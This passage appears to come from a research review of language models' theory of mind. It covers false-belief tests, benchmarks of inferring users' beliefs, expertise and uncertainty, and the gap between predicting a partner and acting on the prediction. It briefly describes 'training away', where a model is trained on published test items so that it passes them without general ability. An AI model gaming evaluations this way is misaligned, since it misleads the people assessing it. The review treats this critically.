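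The argument works only if no other difficulty causes the failure. A child who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong by losing track of a digit. The transparent bag makes the story harder in a similar way, because the reader has to combine a fact about plastic with a fact about Sam. The question about Mark adds no such step, so it is Ullman's most persuasive case despite its wording.

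Kosinski had posed a dilemma. If language models pass the tests that psychologists give to children, either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Kosinski accepted the first option. Ullman answered that the models do not really pass, but he expected later models to, so he also argued that the dilemma fails even then. People judge whether something has a mind partly by how it produces its behaviour. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who sincerely says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a recording of the same words. Children have also met far less language than a model has, so memorised examples are a less likely explanation of their success. A test that provides good evidence about children can therefore provide poor evidence about models.

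If passing a test is never enough, as this answer implies, a sceptic has to say what would be, and Ullman gives no test that would settle the question. He deliberately didn't publish a program for generating altered stories, because developers could train a model on its output until it passed without having learned anything general. Conversational grounding raises a narrower question than the one he and Kosinski were debating, because a chatbot that correctly judged what each new user knew would be useful whatever was going on inside it. The arithmetic example is relevant because a system that has memorised its answers will probably fail with the next unusual user.

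Ullman's experiment was small, so it is limited evidence about language models in general. He wrote the stories by hand, looking for failures, and tested one model. He mentions a few more versions that the model also failed, including one in which the cat's tail sticks out of the box. He didn't give any of the stories to people, so readers had to assume that people would find them easy.

### Why the altered stories were hard

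Natalie Shapira and colleagues soon repeated the transparent-container test on a larger set of stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got only 18.8% right, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the result did not depend on Ullman's choice of story.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the step at which the models went wrong. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added one unstated inference at a time to the text and ran each version of 14 such stories 20 times.

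GPT-4 got 20% right on the unchanged stories. Accuracy stayed at 20% when "transparent" was replaced with "see-through" and when the story added that anyone could see inside. It rose to 40% when the story said that Anna looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it said that she looked and recognised what was inside. Pi and colleagues also tested whether any extra sentence about Anna's mind would help as much. GPT-4 scored 27% when the story said that she recognised what the label said, and 56% when it said that she visualised what was inside. GPT-3.5 improved less, reaching 54% when the story said that Anna looked and recognised what was inside.

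Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take this to mean that the models understood beliefs well enough but knew too little about the physical world, since a program that learns from text has never seen a transparent bag. The experiment doesn't quite support that reading, because explaining transparency made no difference. GPT-4 succeeded when it was told what Anna had recognised, which is a fact about her mind. Pi and colleagues point out that working out what people know from what they can see is a basic part of theory of mind. Their experiment shows that GPT-4 could use a fact about what Anna knew but often failed to infer it. It also makes pure pattern-matching unlikely, because the version GPT-4 passed was no closer to Kosinski's original stories than the ones it failed.

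In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Some critics replied that these published tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. Strachan's group also found that people do worse on altered stories like Ullman's than on the originals, and that the models did even worse. So the alterations are not as trivial as Ullman's title suggests, but they are harder for models than for people.

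Kosinski avoided familiar tests in the 2024 version of his study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, by using 40 new false-belief tasks written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. This is lower than the 93% he first reported for the weaker GPT-3.5, though the tasks were different.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept part of the criticism of Ullman's earlier paper, agreeing that altered stories often demand more than reasoning about beliefs. A reader may fail because the story also requires keeping track of more people or working out some physics. They recommend including control questions that test these demands separately, and comparing models with people instead of assuming that people get everything right.

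Hu and colleagues also describe a problem with turning a puppet play into text. A child watching a play sees everything at once and decides what to attend to, but a reader sees only what the writer chose to mention and assumes there was a reason for mentioning it. If the story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label. Ullman's transparent-bag story may have a milder version of this problem. It ends with Sam reading the label, and a reader could wonder why the writer mentions this if Sam can already see the popcorn.

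Passing a test can also mislead. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually there. If a company keeps training its model on the examples that critics publish, the model will pass those examples while its way of solving them stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare the model to a machine that adds each multiplication it gets wrong to a table of answers.

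They think much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Kosinski asked whether models give the same answers as people, while Ullman asked whether they reach those answers in a similar way. GPT-4 could give the same answers as people but reach them differently.

### Tests across many models and situations

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared models with people, which Ullman's study did not do, but they used ordinary stories rather than altered ones. In each of their 192 short passages, one character moves an object while another is either present or absent. They had 41 openly available models complete a final sentence about where the second character thinks the object is or will look for it. The human answers came from 613 people, who each read one passage.

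People were right 82.7% of the time. The 41 models averaged 56.4%, not far above guessing, and the best reached 74.5%. In 14 of the models, the probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The models came from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Many were small and none was a leading commercial model, so the averages are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use. The human score is more useful, because it shows that a model could get about 17% of these plain stories wrong and still do as well as people.

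Trott and colleagues also found a wording effect that bears on Ullman's results. Both people and models were more likely to name the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The researchers suggest that writers often use "thinks" when the thought is false, so the word is a sign of a possible mistake. In all four of Ullman's cat stories, GPT-3.5 favored the wrong answer more strongly on the sentence with "thinks" than on the one about where the man would look. The difference was largest for Mark, at 99% versus 54%. Some of that 99% may therefore reflect a way of reading "thinks" that people share.

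Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, examined how a model reaches its answers. They reasoned that a model with a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should make matching predictions in situations with the same structure. They wrote two sets of stories to test this.

In one set, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about what they hold may be false, and he may dislike one of the fruits. He should open the box unless he believes it holds only the fruit he dislikes. In the other set, a man at a film festival can see a film that starts in five minutes or one that starts in 90. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Each fruit story has a matching film story with the same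 solution.

GPT-4o's predictions about the fruit agreed best with a rule that combined Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. This test was fairly easy, because "box" was the right answer 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions about films also agreed best with this rule, but less closely. The correlation between its predictions in the fruit and film sets was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. Muchovej and colleagues then reversed the task, giving GPT-4o the man's action and asking what he believed or liked. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two sets, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about likes hardly matched at all, with a correlation of 0.18. When they gave the inferred beliefs and likes back to GPT-4o, it often did not predict the action it had just explained.

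This last result is the most damaging, because the model gave inconsistent answers about a single situation. The comparison between the two sets is more open to dispute, because waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a much bigger sacrifice than crossing a room. A sensible person might answer differently too, and the paper reports no scores for people. GPT-4o was the only model tested, in November 2024. But the weak result for likes is a concern for anyone building a chatbot, because chatbots constantly have to infer what people want from what they have said and done.

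### How newer models do

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on altered stories. De Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering. These were GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, and Claude was also tested with its reasoning switched off. Ullman's stories were public and might have been in the training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles.

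All the models answered correctly every time on ordinary Sally and Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on second-order versions. The models were nearly perfect on a set of stories about lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, with a few errors on sarcasm and double bluff.

The models did well on five of Ullman's alterations: the four changes to the bag story, and the one in which someone tells the main character about the move. Each alteration had two questions, and partly correct reasoning earned half marks. Claude scored 10 out of 10 on these, R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. Claude without reasoning scored 7. In one answer it said that Jake, who had put toys in a shoe box and written "nike shoes" on it himself, would believe that the box held shoes. It corrected itself when the experimenters asked why.

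Nearly every model failed two other alterations, in which the returning character should be able to see where the object is now. GPT-5 scored half marks when the containers were transparent, and every other model scored zero. All the models scored zero when the object was on top of the containers instead of inside them. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude listed the events in order, called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Its answer did not mention that he might see the flower when he came in.

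De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two are hard because a reader has to picture the room. Claude's words also fit Ullman's suspicion that models recognise a familiar kind of story and give its usual answer. Nobody gave the new tests to people, so we don't know how many people would make the same mistake. The reported results don't include the last of Ullman's alterations, the question about the person who moved the object.

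De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models find answers more reliably when they could already sometimes find them, and doubt that it gives them a new kind of understanding. Claude's self-correction about the shoe box is consistent with this. In another experiment, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 read a false-belief story and gave almost 100% to the container where the character had reason to look, whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high. GPT-4o's answers were much less consistent.

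Scores on ToMi have not risen in the same way. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave several models 254 ToMi questions and had them return only an answer label. GPT-5.6-Luna got 70.9% right, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59.1%, and a 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo 72.4%. These figures can't be compared with the 60% that Sap and colleagues reported, because the selection of questions was different. Models might also score higher if they reasoned at length first. De Haan and colleagues, using other researchers' results, report that reasoning models beat most others on a range of theory-of-mind benchmarks, including a rewritten version of ToMi. But when a model from 2023 does as well as one from 2026, the score may depend as much on the format and on faults in the questions as on theory of mind.

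Results are still mixed, but much better than in 2022. Leading models solve standard false-belief stories almost without error, as well as most of the altered versions that GPT-3.5 failed. They still tend to miss cases in which a character could correct a false belief just by looking. The older results that Shaikh and colleagues cite no longer support a general claim that language models can't work out what people believe.

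### From a character in a story to a user

Stories like these measure what researchers call literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about a mental state correctly. *EnactToM* (2026) makes this point about ToMi and other written tests, and adds that fixed tests lose their value as models improve and as the questions enter training data. Even with new questions every day, a more basic difference between a story and a conversation would remain.

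In a false-belief story, the reader knows more than the character. The reader has been told that the cat is in the box, and has to set this aside to predict what John will do. A chatbot usually knows less than its user. The applicant, for example, has facts that the chatbot needs, and the chatbot has to notice what is missing and ask. The stories about Sam, John and Adu don't require this.

The stories also include who saw what, and the answer is always one of two places. Real users rarely say what they know, and they may want several things at once or not yet know what they want. Researchers can get closer to real conversation by giving a simulated user facts hidden from the model and testing whether the model finds them.

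Some failures on stories do carry over to conversation. A model that overlooks what Adu can see from the doorway may also overlook what a user can see. If the applicant says she has the job advert open, the chatbot should infer that she can check the closing date and doesn't need an explanation of what the advert contains. A model that misses such inferences in a three-line story containing every relevant fact is unlikely to make them reliably in a long conversation.

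## Tests of whether models can infer what a user believes and knows

A chatbot has to infer what its users believe, know and doubt from a few messages and sometimes from what they have already tried. Most tests of this ability concern belief, and one of the most detailed covers people who have misunderstood their own problem.

### Inferring a mistaken belief from someone's actions

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SynchToM. In one of its cases, a Western home cook making Chinese hot pot puts sesame paste into boiling water. The paste is a dipping sauce and will not mix with water, but the cook has used miso and curry pastes that dissolve and assumes that this one is a soup base too. When it doesn't dissolve, the cook concludes that it needs more heat or stirring.

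Every case has the same structure. The user sees only part of the true state of affairs, o, which here is the undissolved paste. From o, a goal, g, and past experience, the user forms a mistaken belief, b, and then acts in ways that would be sensible if b were true. The model being tested is given o, g and a record of the user's actions and their results, τ, but not b. It has to infer from the actions which belief would explain them.

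Ruan and colleagues use Bayes' rule to define how an ideal observer would do this:

P(b | o, g, τ) = P(τ | o, g, b) × P(b | o, g) / P(τ | o, g).

The left side is the probability that the user holds belief b, given everything the model has seen. The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that belief would have acted this way. The second is how common the belief is among people in this situation, regardless of what this user did. The denominator is the probability of the actions averaged over every belief the user might hold, which makes the probabilities of those beliefs add up to 1.

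As an example with invented numbers, suppose the observer initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the cook believing the paste is a soup base and 0.7 to the cook believing the jar has gone off. Someone who thinks the paste is a soup base will turn up the heat with probability 0.8. Someone who thinks it has gone off will do so with probability 0.1, and is more likely to open another jar. If the cook turns up the heat, the probability of the soup-base belief rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. If the cook then stirs harder, and this action is as likely under each belief as turning up the heat was, the probability rises to about 0.96.

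The models had to describe the user's belief in words, describe the user's background and habits (the profile), and propose a solution to the real problem, but they were not asked to do this calculation. In the hot pot case, InternLM-3, a small model, accepted the cook's mistake and suggested adding egg yolks or cornstarch to make the paste dissolve. GPT-5 explained that the paste was a dipping sauce and suggested other ways to make the broth.

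SynchToM has 390 cases: 120 on users' preferences, 100 on education, 100 on software and 70 on cultural differences. Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models with zero, five and ten turns of the user's action history. Each score is the percentage of yes-or-no criteria that an answer met. The table gives GPT-5's scores for identifying the user's belief and for solving the problem.

| Domain | Belief, no history | Belief, ten turns | Solution, no history | Solution, ten turns |
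|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42 | 61 | 39 | 81 |
| Culture | 71 | 81 | 51 | 73 |
| Software | 68 | 70 | 40 | 69 |
| Education | 59 | 65 | 57 | 68 |

GPT-5 often identified the user's belief and did better after seeing what the user had done. It was weaker on profiles, scoring between 43 and 60 even with ten turns. Other models did much worse. Llama 4 Scout, for example, scored between 26 and 39 on belief with the full history.

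The software row casts some doubt on the idea that GPT-5 solved problems by working out what users believed. Ten turns of history raised its solution score by almost 30 points but its belief score by only two points. The history records the result of each thing the user tried, which is evidence about the bug as well as the programmer. A model can use it to find the bug while learning almost nothing more about what the programmer thinks.

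### Supplying the right belief, or the wrong one

Ruan and colleagues tested whether knowing the user's belief helps by giving three models the user's actual belief and profile. In another condition, they gave the models a belief and profile from a different, randomly chosen case. This comes closer to a test of cause and effect than comparing scores does, because the experimenters control what the model is told about the user.

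With no history, the correct information raised all three models' solution scores in all four domains, and the shuffled information lowered every score. Gemini 3 Pro gained an average of about 9 points across the domains with the correct information and lost about 10 with the shuffled. The largest gain was MiniMax-M2.1's in the culture cases, from 36 to 68.

After ten turns of history, these effects were smaller. Gemini 3 Pro gained about 4 points from the correct information and lost about 1 from the shuffled information. In two of the twelve comparisons, a model did slightly worse with the correct belief and profile than without them. So information about the user mattered most when the model had little other context, as is usually the case when a user sends a chatbot their first message.

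The experiment's result may also have a simpler explanation. Knowing that the cook thinks the paste is a soup base nearly gives away the problem. The shuffled information might be that the cook has misunderstood a software setting, and such irrelevant text could lower the score by distracting the model. A fairer control would give the model a belief that is plausible in the situation but that this user doesn't hold.

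The beliefs of users in SynchToM are easier to infer than those of real users. A language model wrote the users' beliefs and actions, with instructions to make every action follow from the belief and to have the user keep that belief after a failed attempt. A second model discarded cases in which the actions didn't indicate the belief clearly enough. Real users try things at random, change their minds, and do things for reasons unrelated to the problem.

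Every user in SynchToM is mistaken, so a model could always assume the user has misunderstood something without lowering its score. The ToMi stories, by contrast, included true beliefs to catch this kind of shortcut.

The scoring is also automatic. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the criteria, and Qwen3-32B, itself one of the 11 models tested, decided whether each answer met them. Ruan and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's scores with those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It gave the same belief score as each of them in just over 70% of cases and the same solution score in about half, though most of the differences were one point. The language models roughly agree about the answers, but people might judge them differently. It is also hard to say how good a belief score of 61 is without scores for people on the same cases.

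### Diagnosing what a student has misunderstood

Research on tutoring comes closer to the missing control, because teachers have already catalogued many of students' mistaken beliefs. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 220 examples of 55 common algebra misconceptions. The models had to choose the right misconception from the whole list, so guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly in 54.5% of cases, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, never did better than 25.5%. The results show that even these small models can often infer a specific false belief from a wrong answer.

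Lee and colleagues then had the models tutor a simulated student, played by GPT-5-mini, and checked whether the student could solve a new problem afterwards. The student succeeded 76.6% of the time when the researchers told the tutor the student's actual misconception, 80.8% when they named a different misconception of the same broad type, and 78.5% when they gave no diagnosis. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

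This appears to contradict SynchToM, but differences between the studies could explain it. In SynchToM, the judge scored the model's own answer. The tutoring study measured any benefit indirectly, through another model's judgement of whether the student had understood, and the student might have recovered with any reasonable teaching. The tutors' size may also matter. They had between 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and in SynchToM the similarly sized Qwen3-8B gained little from the correct information outside the culture cases. The tutors may also have processed the diagnosis without changing how they taught. Finally, the tutoring study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

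The same study shows how much the scoring method can affect the results. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 tutoring dialogues in three ways. Students succeeded 42.1% of the time when the final answer had to match exactly, 45.8% when a program compared only the numbers and allowed some tolerance, and 81.3% when GPT-5-mini judged the dialogues. With two other models as judges, the rates were 75.4% and 78.2%. Unlike the SynchToM researchers, Lee and colleagues checked their judges against people, on 200 dialogues. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.74 and 0.91 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). This is some evidence that models can judge whether a student has understood, but not that they can judge whether an answer has identified a hidden belief.

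Models also tend to report misunderstandings where there are none. When Lee and colleagues showed the five models more of a tutoring conversation, the models became more likely to call the student's answer wrong. On a set containing both right and wrong answers, the share of correct answers they recognised as correct fell from 44% to 20%.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a related bias in three models that classified what had gone wrong in dialogues between tutors and school pupils. Whatever the human annotators had decided, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a gap in the pupil's conceptual understanding. They did this 61% of the time when the annotators had identified a slip in procedure, although there were only six such cases. They were also less likely than the annotators to answer that no diagnosis was justified. Because the models shared this bias, they agreed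 with one another more than with the annotators, which is a reason for caution when one model checks another's scores.

A chatbot that always infers a misunderstanding would be irritating to use. If an applicant leaves a qualification out of her cover letter, she may have forgotten it or the advert may have told her to omit it, but the chatbot would explain to her what qualifications are for.

### Telling a user's belief from the facts

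A model can fail to acknowledge a user's belief even when the user states it outright. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of questions that tests whether language models can distinguish between facts, beliefs and knowledge. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is yes, even though the claim about Sydney is false.

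The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o was right about 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

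The models did much better with other people's beliefs. The newer models' accuracy was 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones when the statement began "Mary believes that", but 34.3% lower when it began "I believe that". A model can therefore do well on stories about characters like Sally and still mishandle the same kind of belief when the user holds it. The press release gives the example of mental health care, where a doctor may need to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat them.

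This task requires no inference, since the user has just said what she believes, but models still get it wrong. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested the effect of phrasing by putting the KaBLE question to ten openly available models in 18 wordings. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

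Nguyen and Salim then looked at what the models wrote while reasoning. In about 43% of a sample of answers, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This is a correlation, so the researchers then changed the instructions. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", forbidding the models to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while requiring them to check lowered it to 37%.

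They also intervened inside the models to reduce each model's attention to the claim as it generated its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly affected the model's ability to identify whether the claims were true. The intervention made little or no consistent difference in the other nine models.

If adding a one-sentence instruction recovers most of the lost accuracy, the models can't have lacked the ability to represent a user's false belief, at least when the user states that belief openly. Nguyen and Salim call the problem "task confusion", meaning that the model answers a question about the world when the user asked about herself. However, they did not test leading commercial models, and nobody knows whether the instruction would keep working over a long conversation.

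The confusion is also partly reasonable, because people rarely ask whether they believe something they have just said they believe. A person who heard the question might assume that the speaker wanted to know whether the belief was true. In ordinary use, the best reply to a user who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is probably that the capital is Canberra. The test allowed only "yes", "no" and "undeterminable", so a model couldn't both acknowledge the belief and correct it, as a good adviser would.

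### Following beliefs as they change

Users also change their minds. An applicant may think at first that her cover letter should repeat her CV, then learn halfway through the conversation that it shouldn't. To make sense of the draft she pasted in at the start, the chatbot has to infer what she believed when she wrote it.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) uses a set of questions called DToM-Track to test whether models can track how a person's beliefs change during a conversation. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for an anniversary dinner and assumes he can book on the day. At turn 4 he learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The model reads the conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about what Alex believed before that turn, what he believes after it, and when his belief changed.

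Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Six models averaged 63.9% on questions about what the person believes after the change and 67.5% on when the change happened, but only 27.7% on what the person believed before it. The best model, Llama 3.3-70B, reached 40.9% on earlier beliefs. Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.1%, so far below guessing that it must have consistently preferred a wrong option. That option was probably the person's new belief, which is one of the choices in the example about Alex. GPT-3 similarly tended to name an object's latest location in the ToMi stories.

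Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in human memory, in which the latest information crowds out what came before. They didn't give the questions to people, so it isn't clear how much worse the models are than people. The models were mostly small or old, and included none of the leading ones of 2026. A Llama model wrote the conversations, with changes of belief planned for particular turns and marked by phrases such as "Actually" and "I just realized". These obvious signals may partly explain why the models were good at identifying when a belief had changed.

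Newer models have done much better on a related test, FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023. In its conversations, someone leaves the room or joins late and misses some information, and the model has to say who knows what. The strictest score counts a conversation as passed only if the model answers every question about the missing information correctly. People passed 87.5% of the conversations, and GPT-4 passed 12.3% in 2023. In 2026, a researcher reran a fifth of the test with newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed more than 60%. The rerun used a language model to grade the answers instead of the original's simpler automatic methods, so some of the improvement may come from the change in grading.

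The newer models were good at identifying what a particular person believed but worse at listing everyone who knew something. Sometimes they included a latecomer who couldn't have heard it, and sometimes they left out someone who had plainly been listening, because that person hadn't said anything to confirm it. A chatbot that made the second mistake would keep explaining things its user already understood.

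Some of the items allow more than one answer. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to a group that includes Elena, who then leaves. Nina joins later, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One model answered that he thinks she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. A reader of the results objected that the test assumes a single correct interpretation of the people in the conversation, when a model's different interpretation may be equally defensible. As in the false-belief stories, the model also reads the whole conversation without taking part in it.

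### Estimating what a user knows

What a user knows affects how a chatbot should explain things and whether a question is worth asking. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking models to rate a user's expertise on a scale from novice to expert.

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, first had GPT-4o estimate a user's expertise from a single question. It judged each question five times, choosing one of five levels or "unknown". Its answers were unstable, with agreement across the five attempts (multi-rater kappa) of 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. On the second set it chose "unknown" 83% of the time. This was often the most sensible answer, since a computer scientist who knows no physics may ask about quantum computing in technical terms, and anyone can paste in a question full of jargon.

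Cao and Huang then built a system that asks users questions before judging their expertise. It looks for signs such as which facts the user knows and whether they follow rules or rely on experience. It learned what to ask, and how to phrase it, by practising on simulated users, some of whom refused to answer badly phrased questions. When tested on users whose level of expertise was known, GPT-4o estimated the level correctly 16–20% of the time without any questions, no better than picking one of the five levels at random. With an average of about 1.2 questions, it was right about 77% of the time on one set and 87% on the other.

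These were simulated users whose knowledge the researchers had restricted to match their level. The figures for human participants were slightly lower, at 69% and 77%. These participants were also playing a role, since the researchers assigned each of them a level and a list of the concepts that someone at that level would know. A real novice has no such list and may think she understands more than she does.

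The result still matters for grounding because a model may appear unable to work out what its users know only because it never asks them. GPT-4o's first guesses were poor because the message lacked the necessary information, which better theory of mind could not have supplied. When the system asked questions, the model could interpret the replies well enough to judge.

Other studies estimate expertise from what users write in ordinary conversation. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) instructs a model to sort users into five levels, describing a beginner as someone who may ask basic questions that a definition or an example can answer, and an expert as someone who can use specialised terms and references. A model that follows these descriptions closely will overestimate users who know the vocabulary but don't understand the subject. *ExPerT* (2026) looks for better evidence in how people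 type as well as what they ask, and compares its estimates with users' ratings of themselves. These ratings come from real people, who can misjudge their own expertise.

A general level of expertise is also only a rough guide to whether someone can answer a particular question. If the applicant is an experienced nurse who is new to writing cover letters, she can say exactly which wards she has worked on but may have no idea how formal the letter should be. Cao and Huang estimate expertise separately for each query, which helps. But they didn't test whether a model can predict which of its own questions a user will be able to answer, which is the prediction a chatbot most needs when deciding whether to ask.

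### Reading how sure someone is

Research on uncertainty has mostly studied people who say how sure they are. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten models and 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thinks rain is. Across 14 expressions such as "unlikely", seven of the models gave probabilities similar to the human answers.

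The models did worse when they had their own information about the claim. Belem and colleagues replaced private matters, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, with facts and falsehoods from general knowledge. The models' numerical estimates of the speaker's confidence should not have depended on whether the claim was true, but they did, considerably more than people's estimates. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two short reports in which scientists thought a claim "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" when the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. The second headline doesn't report how sure the scientists in the text were, although most readers will prefer it to a confident one.

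This resembles the KaBLE results, where the truth of a claim affected models' answers about what the user believed. Nguyen and Salim's experiment shows the two problems together. The five largest models they tested acknowledged users' false beliefs at least 73% of the time when users claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points when users claimed to be 100% confident. The models were therefore least likely to acknowledge the beliefs of users who were both wrong and certain, who would probably mind most.

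Newer models interpret words like "unlikely" much as people do when the words are presented on their own. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 such expressions into numbers. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and mostly gave similar values. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people put at about 37%, though people also disagree with each other about that word. The study deliberately left out any speaker or claim, so its results don't show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's confidence with their own.

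People often reveal doubt in conversation without stating it, which makes it harder to infer. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) had eight models read social conversations, negotiations and task-based dialogues and estimate how uncertain the speakers were about an outcome the text didn't reveal. The models explained at most 7% of the variation between speakers, where 0% is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The models are now old, and the poor results may partly reflect how little a transcript shows of its speakers' private thoughts.

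There is less evidence on whether models can infer uncertainty than on whether they can infer belief. SynchToM, KaBLE and DToM-Track all test models on what someone believes, and researchers have tried several models from 2025 and 2026 on questions of this kind. There is little evidence on unspoken doubt beyond Sicilia and Alikhani's experiment, yet this is often the kind of doubt an adviser has to notice. For example, a job applicant who can't decide whether to mention her two years out of work may just list her jobs and leave those years out, without ever writing "probably" or "I'm not sure".

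## Inferring a belief compared with acting on it

A chatbot can correctly infer what a user believes and still reply as if it hadn't. Asking the chatbot about the belief won't reveal this problem, so several research groups have compared models' answers about other people's minds with what the models do next.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the term literal theory of mind for the ability to predict what others will do or what mental states lie behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. People who can predict a partner generally use the prediction, so psychologists can learn a lot just by asking questions. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a language model that can predict a partner will also use the prediction.

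They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player gives up by not responding to a partner in the best way. Over T rounds, this is

regret = (r*(1) − r(1)) + (r*(2) − r(2)) + … + (r*(T) − r(T)),

where r*(t) is the reward that the best response would earn in round t and r(t) is what the player earns.

The simplest example is rock, paper, scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret (how far it fell short of the best possible score) was 0.97 points per round, about the same as for choosing moves at random. If it had always played the move that beat its own prediction, its regret would have been only 0.05. Mixtral did best of the language models, with a regret of 0.54. Most of the models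 chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, which is sensible against an unknown opponent but not against one that keeps making the same move.

These are old models, and the opponent had no beliefs to infer. A model can predict "rock" after a long list of rocks without inferring anyone's beliefs. The experiment does show that a model can make an accurate prediction and then fail to act on it. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a similar result from a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. GPT-4 suggested taking turns when researchers asked it for a solution, but it didn't do so when it played.

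The use explanation predicts this combination of good literal and poor functional theory of mind, whereas the capacity explanation predicts that both will be poor. Finding the combination doesn't prove the use explanation, because trouble with planning or training that rewarded a different action could also produce it.

### Predicting what an unaware person will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who are missing some information. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers approved in every respect.

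The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
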